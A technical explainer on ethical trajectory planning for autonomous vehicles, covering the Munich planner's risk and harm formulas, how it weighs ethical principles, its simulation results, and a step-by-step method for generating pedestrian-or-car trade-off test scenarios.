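To decide whether a manoeuvre is harmless, a tester must estimate how likely it is to injure each person, and how badly. A planner from the Technical University of Munich makes this estimate for every trajectory it could take, then chooses partly by how each trajectory divides the risk. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes the planner. The planner's code is public, so a tester could use its risk estimates to sort generated scenarios even when testing a different planner.

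### From a trajectory to a risk

The planner generates candidate trajectories for the next two seconds by combining several positions across the road with several speeds. It calculates the risk to each road user on each candidate and sorts the candidates into four levels. The first and lowest level holds trajectories that the car physically could not drive, the second holds those that contain a collision, the third holds those that exceed a limit on risk, and the fourth holds those with none of these faults. The planner calculates a cost for each trajectory in the highest level that isn't empty and selects the one with the lowest cost. It repeats the process a tenth of a second later.

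The risk to a road user is R = p · H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would cause that person, on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network uses a map and up to two seconds of each road user's past movement to predict their future positions as a normal distribution around the most likely path. At each moment, p is the share of that distribution that overlaps the ego vehicle's planned position.

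Because p and H change along the trajectory u, the planner uses the highest value of their product:

R(u) = max over times t of p(u, t) · H(u, t).

Adding up the risk at each moment would count the same collision many times, since a pedestrian who is in the car's path after 1.0 seconds is probably still there after 1.1 seconds.

### The injury curves

The harm model first works out how abruptly a collision changes each party's speed. For road users A and B, with masses m, speeds v and an angle α between their directions of travel, the change for A is

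Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α).

The square root is the speed at which the two parties approach each other, and the fraction in front gives the lighter party the larger change in speed. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 m/s and the car's by 0.5 m/s. If two cars of equal mass are both travelling at 10 m/s, each car's speed changes by 10 m/s in a head-on crash and by 7.1 m/s in a right-angle crash.

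An S-shaped curve then converts Δv into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)).

The constants c₀ and c₁ set the position and steepness of the curve, and c_area shifts it according to which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The Munich team fitted separate curves to US crash records for people protected by a vehicle body and people without that protection. At the same Δv, H is higher for an unprotected person.

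H is the estimated probability of a serious injury, meaning grade 3 or higher on a standard medical scale. The model therefore gives the same value to a 30% chance of a badly broken leg and a 30% chance of death. Geisslinger and colleagues chose this because they did not want the software to rank death against lifelong disability. In the street scene, though, the pedestrian may be more likely to die than the people in the second car even if both are equally likely to be seriously injured, and H would not reflect that difference.

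### What the EU's experts asked for

Much of the planner's design follows *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report for the European Commission that makes 20 recommendations. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation on the planner, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), explains how those recommendations shaped the design.

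Recommendation 5 is to redress inequalities in vulnerability among road users. To address it, the planner uses a separate injury curve for unprotected people and penalizes unequal risks. Recommendation 6 is to manage dilemmas through shared principles for distributing risk, so the planner has no special mode for dilemmas and combines several principles at all times. A further recommendation, to promote a culture of responsibility, led to a term that gives less weight to the risk faced by people who caused the danger.

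The planner only partly meets recommendation 8, which asks for user choice and ongoing ways to consent. Its weights are adjustable, but passengers and other road users cannot adjust them. The harm model ignores age and sex, following European and German rules against weighing people by personal characteristics.

### Five principles as formulas

For n road users with risks R₁ to R_n, the lowest-total-risk principle, which the Munich team calls the Bayes principle, minimises the average:

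J_B = (R₁ + … + R_n) / n.

On its own, this would accept a very high risk to one person if it saved slightly more risk elsewhere. The equality principle counters that by penalising the average difference between pairs of people:

J_E = (sum of |R_i − R_j| over all pairs) / (number of pairs).

Equality also has a weakness, since under it two people at equally high risk score better than two people at low but slightly different risks. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) reuses these two terms as a cost for training a policy.

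Priority for the worst-off, or maximin, considers only the most severe harm that anyone could suffer:

J_M = (max H_i)^γ, with γ ≥ 1.

Because this term leaves out probability, it would be much larger than the others. Raising it to the power γ brings it down to a similar size.

The responsibility principle gives each road user a value r_i from 0 up to, but not including, 1. A pedestrian who crosses against a red light, for instance, would get a higher value than one who crosses on green. The discount is J_R = r₁R₁ + … + r_nR_n, and the full risk cost is

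J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R.

With r_i = 0.5, a person's risk counts half as much in the average. This requires dividing by n, which the 2022 version of the formula does not do. With three road users, each person's risk has a weight of one third in the average, so subtracting half of that risk without dividing by n would leave a negative weight, and the formula would favor endangering that person. Geisslinger corrected this in the dissertation.

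The fifth principle, a maximum acceptable risk R_max, filters out trajectories that exceed it. The planner may choose one of these only if no valid alternative exists, and it then minimises J alone, ignoring comfort and progress.

### One decision, different answers

Suppose a cyclist runs a red light in front of the ego vehicle, which carries one passenger. A car with only a driver is in the next lane. The ego vehicle can brake in its lane or move over. The table gives invented values of p × H for each person.

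| Person | Brake in lane | Move over |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.070 | 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005 |
| Driver of the other car | 0 | 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.040 |
| Passenger in the ego vehicle | 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002 | 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.020 |

The five principles then divide three to two.

| Principle | Brake in lane | Move over | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average risk | 0.024 | 0.022 | Move over |
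| Smallest differences | 0.047 | 0.023 | Move over |
| Least severe worst harm (γ = 1) | 0.35 | 0.50 | Brake |
| Average risk, cyclist's r = 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.021 | Brake |
| Nobody above R_max = 0.05 | Cyclist at 0.070 | Highest is 0.040 | Move over |

A planner using maximin brakes because moving over leaves a 1% chance of hitting the cyclist at a higher speed, and maximin treats that collision as if it were certain. Braking makes the cyclist's risk 14 times as high as moving over would, even though maximin is meant to protect the worst-off person.

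The limit of 0.05 is high compared with the values Geisslinger tested, which ranged from 0.001 down to 0.000001. At those lower limits, both trajectories would exceed the limit and the filter would have no effect. The same will happen in nearly every trade-off scenario, so the other four principles and their weights would determine who bears the risk.

### Results in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in about 2,000 simulated scenarios from Europe, the United States and China, some recorded and others made by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimises only the ego vehicle's risk and a standard planner that ignores risk. They gave equal weight to all the principles they tested. They left out the responsibility principle because the simulated traffic never reacts, so avoiding a collision is entirely up to the ego vehicle.

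Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner exposed the ego vehicle to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. In the simulated crashes, however, total harm to everyone outside the ego vehicle was similar under both planners, which the team attributes to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

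In the dissertation, Geisslinger repeated the test with weights from a survey and added planners that follow a single principle. The table gives total harm, the sum of H over all crashes. The column for other vehicles is the published total for everyone outside the ego vehicle minus the figure for vulnerable road users.

| Planner | Ego vehicle | Other vehicles | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
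| Lowest total risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Ethical (all three) | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 1.91, or 56%. Harm to the ego vehicle rose by 0.51 and harm to people in other vehicles by 1.07, about twice as much, although Geisslinger describes the change as a shift of harm to the ego vehicle. In the street scene, this would mean that protecting the pedestrian increases harm to the second car's occupants more than to the ego vehicle's own passengers.

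These differences rest on little data. A single crash can add as much as 1 to a person's total, so two very severe crashes could account for the whole improvement among vulnerable road users. The advantage over the standard planner is much larger, but the selfish planner also achieves most of it. Most of the reduction in total harm therefore comes from estimating risk at all, and the choice of principles mainly affects who bears the remaining harm.

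Adding a maximum acceptable risk reduced the ethical planner's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00 at the best setting, R_max = 0.00001, but hardly changed how the harm was divided. A limit ten times stricter raised the total to 12.73, possibly because cautious driving can cause crashes when other vehicles never react.

Geisslinger also measured how far apart the trajectories selected under different principles were after two seconds. They were often close together, but in some scenarios the average distance was more than 10 metres. The dissertation suggests collecting such cases into a library for ethical testing. A scenario generator could use this distance as a search objective, but it would have to check that the risks are substantial, because the trajectories can differ even when the risks are tiny.

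No one has yet shown that the planner can run fast enough in a car. On one laptop processor core, predicting five road users' movements and working out where they could legally go took about 107 milliseconds, longer than the planner's 100-millisecond cycle. Each candidate trajectory added about 2.7 milliseconds. Geisslinger expects faster code and parallel computing to solve this, and planned to install the relevant functions on the university's research vehicle, EDGAR.

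### Risk as other road users see it

The Munich planner estimates the probability of each collision from the ego vehicle's own predictions. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that this misses part of the risk. For example, when an automated car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its software may predict a safe gap even though the other driver doesn't know the car is there and could move into its path.

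Their planner therefore estimates two risks for every other road user. One uses the ego vehicle's uncertainty about that person's movements, and the other uses that person's uncertainty about the ego vehicle's. Averaging the first kind over all road users and over the next few seconds gives an egoistic cost J_e, and averaging the second gives an altruistic cost J_a. The collective cost is the mean of the two:

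J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2.

The planner minimises whichever cost the tester selects, together with its deviation from the intended path and speed.

Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 in merging traffic and 65 on an American motorway. Since a car cannot observe what other drivers expect it to do, they assumed low, moderate or high uncertainty about those expectations. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic planner and three times each with the altruistic and collective planners.

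Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the ego vehicle's risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered every other road user's by 8.4% to 22.3%. Total risk fell or stayed about the same, depending on the assumed uncertainty, and fell most when uncertainty was low. The altruistic planner had the highest total risk because it put the ego vehicle at much greater risk without consistently protecting the others much more.

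In one merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers had little uncertainty about what it would do, and waited for a larger gap when their uncertainty was moderate or high. That is sensible driving, but it also shows that "risk" here partly measures how much the planner's actions would surprise others. The study doesn't report crash or injury figures, so a 22% lower risk cost doesn't mean 22% less harm. The overall figure also mostly reflects T-junctions, which make up 80% of the scenarios and get about 97% of the weight if the averaging formula is applied as printed.

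Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the Munich planner for ignoring differences between road users in both uncertainty and severity. They are right about uncertainty, but the Munich harm model does account for differences in severity by calculating a separate Δv for each party and using a different curve for unprotected people. The 2026 experiments treat severity more simply. They use a model based on kinetic energy, which the team adjusted in a way that made the two perspectives more alike.

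Both planners also ignore collisions between other road users. If the ego vehicle swerves and another car hits a cyclist while avoiding it, neither planner's cost function includes the cyclist's injury.

### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights open in 2022 and said society should agree on them. The dissertation took a first step with an online survey of nine questions about how to divide risk between two unnamed people. Respondents answered as outside observers. In one question, the first option gave one person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and left the other unharmed. The second option gave one person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20% chance of a harm of 1.0. Both options have a total risk of 0.48, so the answer depends on how much the respondent cares about equality and about the worst possible injury.

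After removing people who clicked through too quickly, Geisslinger had 247 responses. The average weights were 53.5% for lowest total risk, 34.7% for maximin and 11.7% for equality, though individual weights varied widely. For 80.6% of respondents, some combination of the three principles could reproduce all nine answers, compared with about 7% if the answers were random, so the model describes these choices well. But about 80% of the respondents were men, most were in their twenties and Germans were heavily overrepresented. Geisslinger concedes that an average is a compromise and doesn't show consensus, and proposes asking people in future whether they could accept a given setting.

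Transferring the survey weights to the planner is also a problem because the survey questions used the worst harm directly, which amounts to γ = 1, whereas the planner uses γ to shrink that term. In the cyclist example, without the responsibility discount or the risk limit, the survey weights give costs of 0.141 for braking and 0.189 for moving over if γ = 1, so the planner brakes. If γ = 10, the costs are 0.0183 and 0.0146, so it moves over. An engineer who adjusts γ to make the terms similar in size can therefore change whom the car endangers without changing the weights the public chose.

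Other critics object to combining the principles at all. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, argue that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. Geisslinger argues that each principle alone leads to choices most people would reject. That is a good reason to use several, but the weights then determine the outcome of every conflict between them. In a later book, which Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*, Kirchmair and Paulo insist that the public has to make such decisions.

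Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, show that the weights can matter a lot even in everyday driving. They scored four ways of dealing with a slow cyclist on a road where overtaking is illegal, from the viewpoints of a policymaker, the driver and the cyclist. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored best and staying behind scored worst, but other weights changed the order.

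### How certain the risks are

The planner treats each H as exact, although Geisslinger publishes 95% confidence bands around the injury estimates. When two trajectories have similar costs, as in the cyclist example, a small error in one injury curve can reverse the choice. The planner also has no information about how many people are in another car or where they sit. In the crash records, impacts on the driver's side looked worse because that seat is nearly always occupied, so Geisslinger made the curves the same for both sides. This removes a bias against front-seat passengers, whose side of the car would otherwise look safer to hit.

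The collision probabilities may be even less reliable. They account for uncertainty about where other road users will go, but not for errors in detecting them. Some predicted positions lie off the road, which makes the probability of a collision on the road too low. When Tolksdorf and colleagues used the same prediction network, it often predicted physically impossible movements with too much confidence, and they had to replace those predictions with a simpler model's.

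Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that ethical decisions need valid risk estimates and that no model will be accurate in every extreme case. They argue that planners already distribute risk implicitly, so an imperfect explicit method is still an improvement. This argument is stronger for ordinary driving, where errors can average out over many trips, than for a single emergency. A tester who uses these estimates to label trade-off scenarios should vary the curves and probabilities within their plausible range, and keep only scenarios in which every manoeuvre is dangerous across that whole range.

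### Whether software can assign responsibility

To assign responsibility, the planner calculates the area that each road user could reach without breaking traffic rules. If a possible collision lies outside a cyclist's area, for instance, the planner treats the cyclist as responsible for it. The planner always assigns motor vehicles a small amount of responsibility because their mass and speed make them more dangerous.

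But breaking a rule is poor evidence of blame. Geisslinger and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who runs into the road to escape an attacker, whom the car cannot distinguish from a careless one. A driver may also swerve to avoid something that the ego vehicle's sensors cannot see. The team replies that a car can use only the information available to it, and that keeping r below 1 ensures that nobody's risk is ignored entirely. But they haven't said how large r should be for any particular violation, and neither of their evaluations tested the principle. In the street scene, where the pedestrian steps out from between parked vans, the value of r could determine whether the car brakes or swerves.

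## Building a pedestrian-or-car scenario step by step

No published generator appears to search road traffic for moral trade-offs directly. The nearest one, *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026), generates ethical tests for other systems, namely power grids, firefighting drones and traffic routing. It learns one model that predicts a scenario's measurable results, such as fire damage, and another that predicts which results a stakeholder would prefer, using pairwise comparisons that GPT-4o makes on the stakeholder's behalf. It chooses new scenarios partly to reduce the uncertainty in both models and partly to produce results that the stakeholder is predicted to like. A trade-off search needs the opposite of that second aim, because a trade-off has no good result.

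People have also written driving dilemmas by hand. *TrolleyMod v1.0* (Behzadan, Minton and Munir, 2018) describes a platform for staging them in CARLA and recording what humans do. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 written cases that vary the number, type and vulnerability of the people on each possible path. Each case is a list of 40 numbers, such as the ego vehicle's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction. The cases contain no trajectories, so a tester cannot check whether a different mix of braking and steering would have saved everyone.

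A tester who wants a pedestrian-or-car scenario therefore has to assemble it from parts that researchers published for other purposes. One way to do so takes seven steps:

1. Pick a recorded scene with two lanes and somewhere a pedestrian could emerge.
2. Sample trajectories for the pedestrian and the second car from a trajectory model.
3. Guide both trajectories so that the best manoeuvre for each party harms the other.
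4. Search for a harmless manoeuvre, and discard the scene if one exists.
5. Discard scenes in which somebody moves implausibly.
6. Vary the distances, the speeds and the people involved.
7. Run the planner on every version and record whom it puts at risk.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole chain.

### Finding a scene and moving the people in it

Existing tools cover the first two steps fairly well. *PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a written request into filters on location, road layout, traffic and speed. Its first result was the right scene in 92.0% of searches, compared with 67.5% for a standard keyword search.

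The pedestrian is harder to generate. Zhou and colleagues found that most generators based on diffusion or older image-generation methods leave out the variety of vulnerable road users. *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (2026) introduces an exception, ControlPed, which is a diffusion model for pedestrian paths. Its first training stage uses 700 nuScenes scenes of ordinary walking. None of them shows a pedestrian heading towards a vehicle, so a second stage adds artificial conflicts.

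For the second car, a tester could use the generator in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, which steers one chosen vehicle through cut-ins and sudden braking. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) instead lets the user specify the type of collision and how many seconds remain before it. But both methods are designed to find crashes, so the third step needs a different objective.

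### An objective for trade-offs

For each manoeuvre m, let T_m be the total risk to everyone in the scene, with risk calculated as in the Munich planner. Let R_P be the pedestrian's risk under the manoeuvre that is safest for the second car's occupants, and R_C the occupants' risk under the manoeuvre that is safest for the pedestrian. If two manoeuvres are equally safe for one party, use the one with the lower total. A suitable score for a scene x is

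J(x) = min over m of T_m − α|R_P − R_C| + β log p_θ(x).

The first term is high only if even the least harmful manoeuvre is dangerous. The second penalises scenes in which one party has much more to lose than the other. The third favours movements to which the trajectory model assigns a high probability. The constants α and β weight the last two terms.

The table applies the first two terms to four versions of the street scene, with α = 1 and invented risks. It leaves out the ego vehicle's passengers.

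| Version | Brake: pedestrian / occupants | Swerve: pedestrian / occupants | Lowest total | Difference between R_P and R_C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next lane empty | 0.20 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian at the bumper | 0.60 / 0 | 0.60 / 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Swerve causes a light scrape | 0.20 / 0 | 0 / 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.18 | −0.16 |
| Swerve causes a serious crash | 0.20 / 0 | 0 / 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

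Only the last version is a trade-off, and only that one gets a positive score. However, the formula can still give a positive score where there is no trade-off. If swerving hits both the second car and the pedestrian, R_P and R_C may be similar even though no manoeuvre spares the pedestrian. The tester should therefore also require that each party's risk falls substantially under the manoeuvre that is best for that party.

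Guided diffusion, as in DiffScene, already favours plausible trajectories, so a tester using that kind of generator can drop the third term. Another option is to search for the most likely scene that meets the definition. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, do this for crashes at a pedestrian crossing. Their search controls the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. The search loses points at every step for departing from expected behaviour, and at least 10,000 points if the run ends without a collision. Since the method accepts any event as its target, a tester could replace "collision" with "trade-off".

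### The distances at which a choice exists

Simple arithmetic shows how narrow the target is. Suppose that the ego vehicle reacts after 0.3 seconds, brakes at 8 m/s² and can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s². A pedestrian steps out and stops in the middle of its path, and the car must move 2 metres sideways to pass with some clearance. At speed v, the distances needed to stop and to swerve are

d_stop = 0.3v + v²/(2 · 8)

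d_swerve = v · (0.3 + √(2 · 2/5)) = 1.19v.

The square root is the time the sidestep takes, about 0.89 seconds. At 70 km/h, or 19.4 m/s, the car needs 29.5 metres to stop but only 23.2 metres to swerve. Braking is enough if the pedestrian is more than 29.5 metres away, and neither manoeuvre works if the pedestrian is closer than 23.2 metres. Between those distances, the car can avoid the pedestrian only by leaving its lane. At 26 metres, for example, a car that only brakes hits the pedestrian at about 27 km/h. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses the same situation as an example, with a car that cannot stop in time but can still steer.

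| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to swerve | Range in which only swerving works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 16.2 m | 16.6 m | None |
| 60 km/h | 22.4 m | 19.9 m | 2.5 m |
| 70 km/h | 29.5 m | 23.2 m | 6.2 m |
| 90 km/h | 46.6 m | 29.9 m | 16.7 m |

The range disappears below about 51.5 km/h, the speed at which the two distances are equal. Reaction time doesn't affect this threshold because it adds the same distance to both manoeuvres. A car with these abilities would therefore gain nothing by swerving at ordinary city speeds on a dry street. If the road is so slippery that the car can brake and steer only half as hard, the threshold falls to about 36 km/h, and the problem can occur at city speeds.

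Even at 70 km/h, the car covers the 6.2 metres in about a third of a second. If the pedestrian had appeared that much earlier, braking alone would have prevented any collision in this range.

### Adding the second car

The tester then adds an occupied car in the next lane, level with the ego vehicle and moving at the same speed. If the lanes are 3 metres wide and both cars are 1.8 metres wide, the gap between them is 1.2 metres, so a 2-metre sidestep would hit the second car. Wider lanes would not help much, because the ego vehicle is still moving sideways at 4.5 m/s as it passes the pedestrian and needs another 2 metres of sideways room to straighten up. Steering the other way would take it into the parked vans and endanger its own passengers, so the tester should include that manoeuvre in the comparison.

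A real car can brake and steer at once, within the limits of its tyres, but the calculation that makes the whole range from 23.2 to 29.5 metres look like a trade-off assumes that it does only one. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total, steering at 5 m/s² leaves √(8² − 5²), or about 6.2 m/s², for braking.

Combining braking and steering changes both ends of the range. The car travels less far forward while it moves sideways, so it can steer around a pedestrian as close as 20.7 metres. It also falls behind the second car as it slows. If it brakes hard for about a third of a second and then brakes and steers together, it can move into the next lane behind that car without hitting anyone, as long as the pedestrian is at least about 25 metres away and nothing is following closely.

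| Manoeuvres considered, at 70 km/h | Pedestrian distances that look like a trade-off |
|---|---|
| Braking or steering | 23.2–29.5 m |
| Braking, or braking while steering at once | 20.7–29.5 m |
| As above, plus dropping behind the second car | 20.7–25 m |

The car can avoid the pedestrian at 26 metres, so the scene does not force a choice. A generator that tested only full braking and an immediate swerve would have wrongly concluded that it did. To force a choice without moving the second car, the tester has to place the pedestrian closer, for example at 23 metres, where braking alone leads to an impact at about 37 km/h.

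At that distance someone gets hit, but one injury would be far worse than the other. If the car swerves, the two cars touch at a closing speed of about 5.5 m/s, which changes each car's speed by about 10 km/h if they weigh the same. The pedestrian's speed would change by about 35 km/h, with no vehicle body for protection. Unless the scrape makes a driver lose control, swerving is much less harmful, and the second term of the objective would penalise the scene. If the car in the next lane were stationary, its occupants' speed would change by about 28 km/h. Replacing that car with a motorcyclist would bring the harms closer together, since even a light contact at 70 km/h could cause a serious fall. Each change to the second vehicle also changes the escape routes, so the tester has to repeat the search for a harmless manoeuvre.

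### Checking for a harmless manoeuvre

Many published checks, including those by Cui and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues, are designed to exclude scenes where a collision is unavoidable. A trade-off search could use the same kind of check to select those scenes instead.

Ruan and colleagues calculate a score, σ, from the gap between the ego vehicle and one attacker, measured separately along and across the ego vehicle's direction of travel. They compare each gap with the shortest braking distance along that axis, assuming instant reactions, then add the distance, ½at², that the vehicle could still move along the other axis before contact. A negative σ is meant to show that no combination of braking and steering can prevent the collision.

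In a trade-off, σ should be at least zero for the pedestrian alone and for the second car alone, but no single trajectory should avoid both. A negative σ is therefore not enough to indicate a trade-off, and confirming that no trajectory avoids both requires a search over complete trajectories. Because σ treats the limits along the two axes separately, it can also overestimate a car's grip. This error is tolerable here because it is more likely to exclude a real trade-off than to admit a false one.

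The check should also match what the car is allowed to do. Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, built a test car that chooses between emergency braking and emergency steering by estimating which leaves less risk. It is designed for pedestrians the sensors detect late, for instance because something blocks the view. To comply with regulation, its emergency steering stays within the lane. In the street scene, that leaves 0.6 metres on either side, which is not enough to pass the pedestrian. A car with this restriction brakes, so the regulation in effect already determines who bears the remaining risk.

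### Would a pedestrian stop there?

The example depends on the pedestrian stopping in the middle of the car's path. Someone who kept walking at 1.4 m/s would leave the path in about 0.9 seconds, while a braking car that starts 23 metres away would take about 1.5 seconds to arrive. By then the pedestrian would be entering the next lane, which creates a different scenario. The outcome therefore depends as much on whether the pedestrian freezes, keeps going or jumps back as on the car's brakes.

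*Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) uses COMMOTIONS, a model that simulates how people perceive a car, decide whether to cross and start moving. Simulated pedestrians differ from one another, and the same pedestrian can act differently on different occasions. At a crossing without traffic lights, about 10% of them crossed before the car when it was 6 seconds away, rising to nearly 100% at 18 seconds. CARLA's standard pedestrian often crossed first even at 6 seconds, which real people seldom do.

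The team then sampled 100 individuals and searched for the timing that brought each one closest to the car. Only eight produced an encounter in which one party reached the crossing point less than 1.5 seconds after the other had left. This suggests that plausible behaviour can still produce dangerous encounters, but that a generator has to find the right person and moment.

Tuning a car's controller on unrealistic pedestrians can make it drive worse. Wang, Dogar and colleagues tuned the distance at which a simple controller starts an emergency stop, once on the dangerous COMMOTIONS cases and once on a rule-based jaywalker that can dash, freeze or turn back. Both versions kept the gap above 1.5 seconds when tested on the 100 human-like pedestrians, but the one tuned on the jaywalker braked sharply in 38% of runs, compared with 17% for the other, and lost five times as much time per encounter.

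These results do not show what would happen in the street scene, because the tests used a car travelling at 30 km/h and gave the pedestrian at least 6 seconds. A pedestrian 23 metres from a car travelling at 70 km/h has 1.2 seconds, and may not have seen the car before stepping out from between parked vans.

Evidence about that last moment has to come from real near-crashes. In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) started with 336 of them, filmed by drones at intersections. They trained simulated pedestrians and drivers to reproduce the evasive movements, continued the training in the CARLA simulator, and generated 198,157 encounters. The simulated pedestrians, like real ones, gave way more often when the car was closer and faster. Because both the pedestrian and the driver react, such a model can show whether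 two alert people would have avoided a collision. However, it covers only intersections, and 336 events is a small sample for estimating how often people freeze.

### From generated cases to real traffic

A generator produces rare events on purpose, so the share of its scenes in which a planner hits somebody is not an accident rate. Importance weights can convert one into the other. If p(x) is the probability of scene x in real traffic and q(x) is its probability under the generator, each generated scene gets the weight w = p(x)/q(x). With h = 1 for a scene in which the planner hits the pedestrian and h = 0 otherwise, the estimated real-world rate from n scenes is

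(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_n h_n) / n.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out and stops at the critical distance once in every million times a car passes parked vans, but half of the generated scenes contain this event. Each of those scenes gets a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million. If the car hits the pedestrian in 300 of 1,000 generated scenes, the estimate is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 collisions per million passes.

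The calculation is only as accurate as the "once in a million" figure, which has to come from a model of real traffic, and models are least accurate for such rare events. Suppose a model describes some movement with a normal distribution but assumes half the true spread. The error is hard to notice for ordinary movements. But a movement that the model places five standard deviations from the average is actually two and a half away, so the model underestimates the chance of anything at least that extreme by a factor of about 20,000. Running more simulations would not reveal the mistake, because every weight contains it.

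Published pedestrian models may not give realistic probabilities for how people move near cars. Koren and colleagues chose a normal distribution in which the average pedestrian holds their course, and they note that real behaviour would also depend on the vehicle's position and the pedestrian's attention. After ControlPed's second training stage, its probabilities partly reflect artificial conflicts that its developers added, so they no longer estimate how often people walk towards cars. The first-stage model is closer to real traffic, but its training data contains no conflicts.

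Large differences between weights can also let a single run largely determine the result, even when the model is right. The effective number of scenes is roughly (sum of w)²/(sum of w²), which is about four if 999 scenes have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000. Weights also cannot restore scenes that the generator never produces. If the search discards every avoidable collision, testers can at best estimate how often trade-offs occur and how the planner handles them, not how often the planner crashes.

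For these reasons, comparisons between planners on the same scenes are more trustworthy than estimated rates. A tester who publishes a rate should repeat the calculation with several pedestrian models and report the spread.

### Finding where the choice flips

A single scene shows one choice. Changing one quantity in small steps shows what the choice depends on. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, do this for ordinary driving. In one test, two parked cars leave a gap that shrinks over 12 versions from 3.64 metres to nothing, and each driving system attempts each version three times. An S-shaped curve then describes the probability that the system tries to drive through a gap of width x:

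P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x*))).

The flip point x* is the width at which the system tries to get through half the time, and k sets how abruptly its behaviour changes. The system TFv6 had a flip point of 2.82 metres, with a 95% interval from 2.59 to 3.06. BridgeDrive and SimLingo had no flip point because they drove on even when the gap was closed. This did not show in the usual driving score. On the blocked versions, SimLingo averaged 52.2 points by pushing past the parked cars, while the systems that always stopped averaged 37.8 to 40.6.

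In a trade-off test, P would be the probability that the planner steers towards the second car, and x could be that car's speed. As the second car slows down, the harm from hitting it rises, so a planner that weighs harm should at some point stop swerving. This flip point also implies how the planner weighs the two risks against each other. If the planner changes its choice where braking leaves the pedestrian with a risk of 0.20 and swerving leaves the occupants with a risk of 0.10, it behaves as if the occupants' risk counted twice as much as the pedestrian's. This inference holds only if the planner responds to risk at all, and the risk estimates also contain errors.

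Pedestrian distance is less suitable for measuring such a preference. Between 20 and 30 metres, the example changes from unavoidable to a trade-off, then to avoidable by dropping behind the second car, and finally to avoidable by braking. If the planner's choice flips at 25 metres, it might only have found the harmless route. The tester should therefore label every version before running it. Bulat and colleagues label their gap tests using measured widths, not by whether an expert driving program succeeds. In one set of 36 runs, that program hit a vending machine every time, although the car could have passed it in every version.

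They also kept the geometry fixed and changed only the object at the roadside. All the systems tested drove past 12 of the 14 objects cleanly in every run, but TFv6 did not drive past a vending machine or a plastic chair in two runs out of three. The same method could replace the pedestrian with a cyclist, or a car with a motorcycle of the same width, to test whether the planner responds to the type of road user or only to their position. Each version needs many runs because CARLA can give different results from identical starting conditions. Bulat and colleagues once got scores of 53.7 and 32.2 on the same test.

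## Moral testing: judging a planner's choice when no answer is agreed to be right

After running a planner on a set of trade-off scenarios, a tester still has to decide whether the planner did well. A run passes an ordinary safety test if there is no collision, but every run of a trade-off scenario puts somebody at risk, and people disagree about which run is right. Trade-off scenarios therefore have no test oracle, which is the software testing term for a way to tell a correct output from a wrong one.

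One solution is to write an answer key from an ethical theory, as Mbrice and colleagues did for their 200 written dilemmas. Under their utilitarian key, the correct action is the one that hits the fewest pedestrians. Under their Kantian key, it is always to keep the car on course, so a program that ignored its input and never steered would get a perfect score. The two keys have the same answer in only 60 cases, so a planner with a perfect score on one would get 30% on the other.

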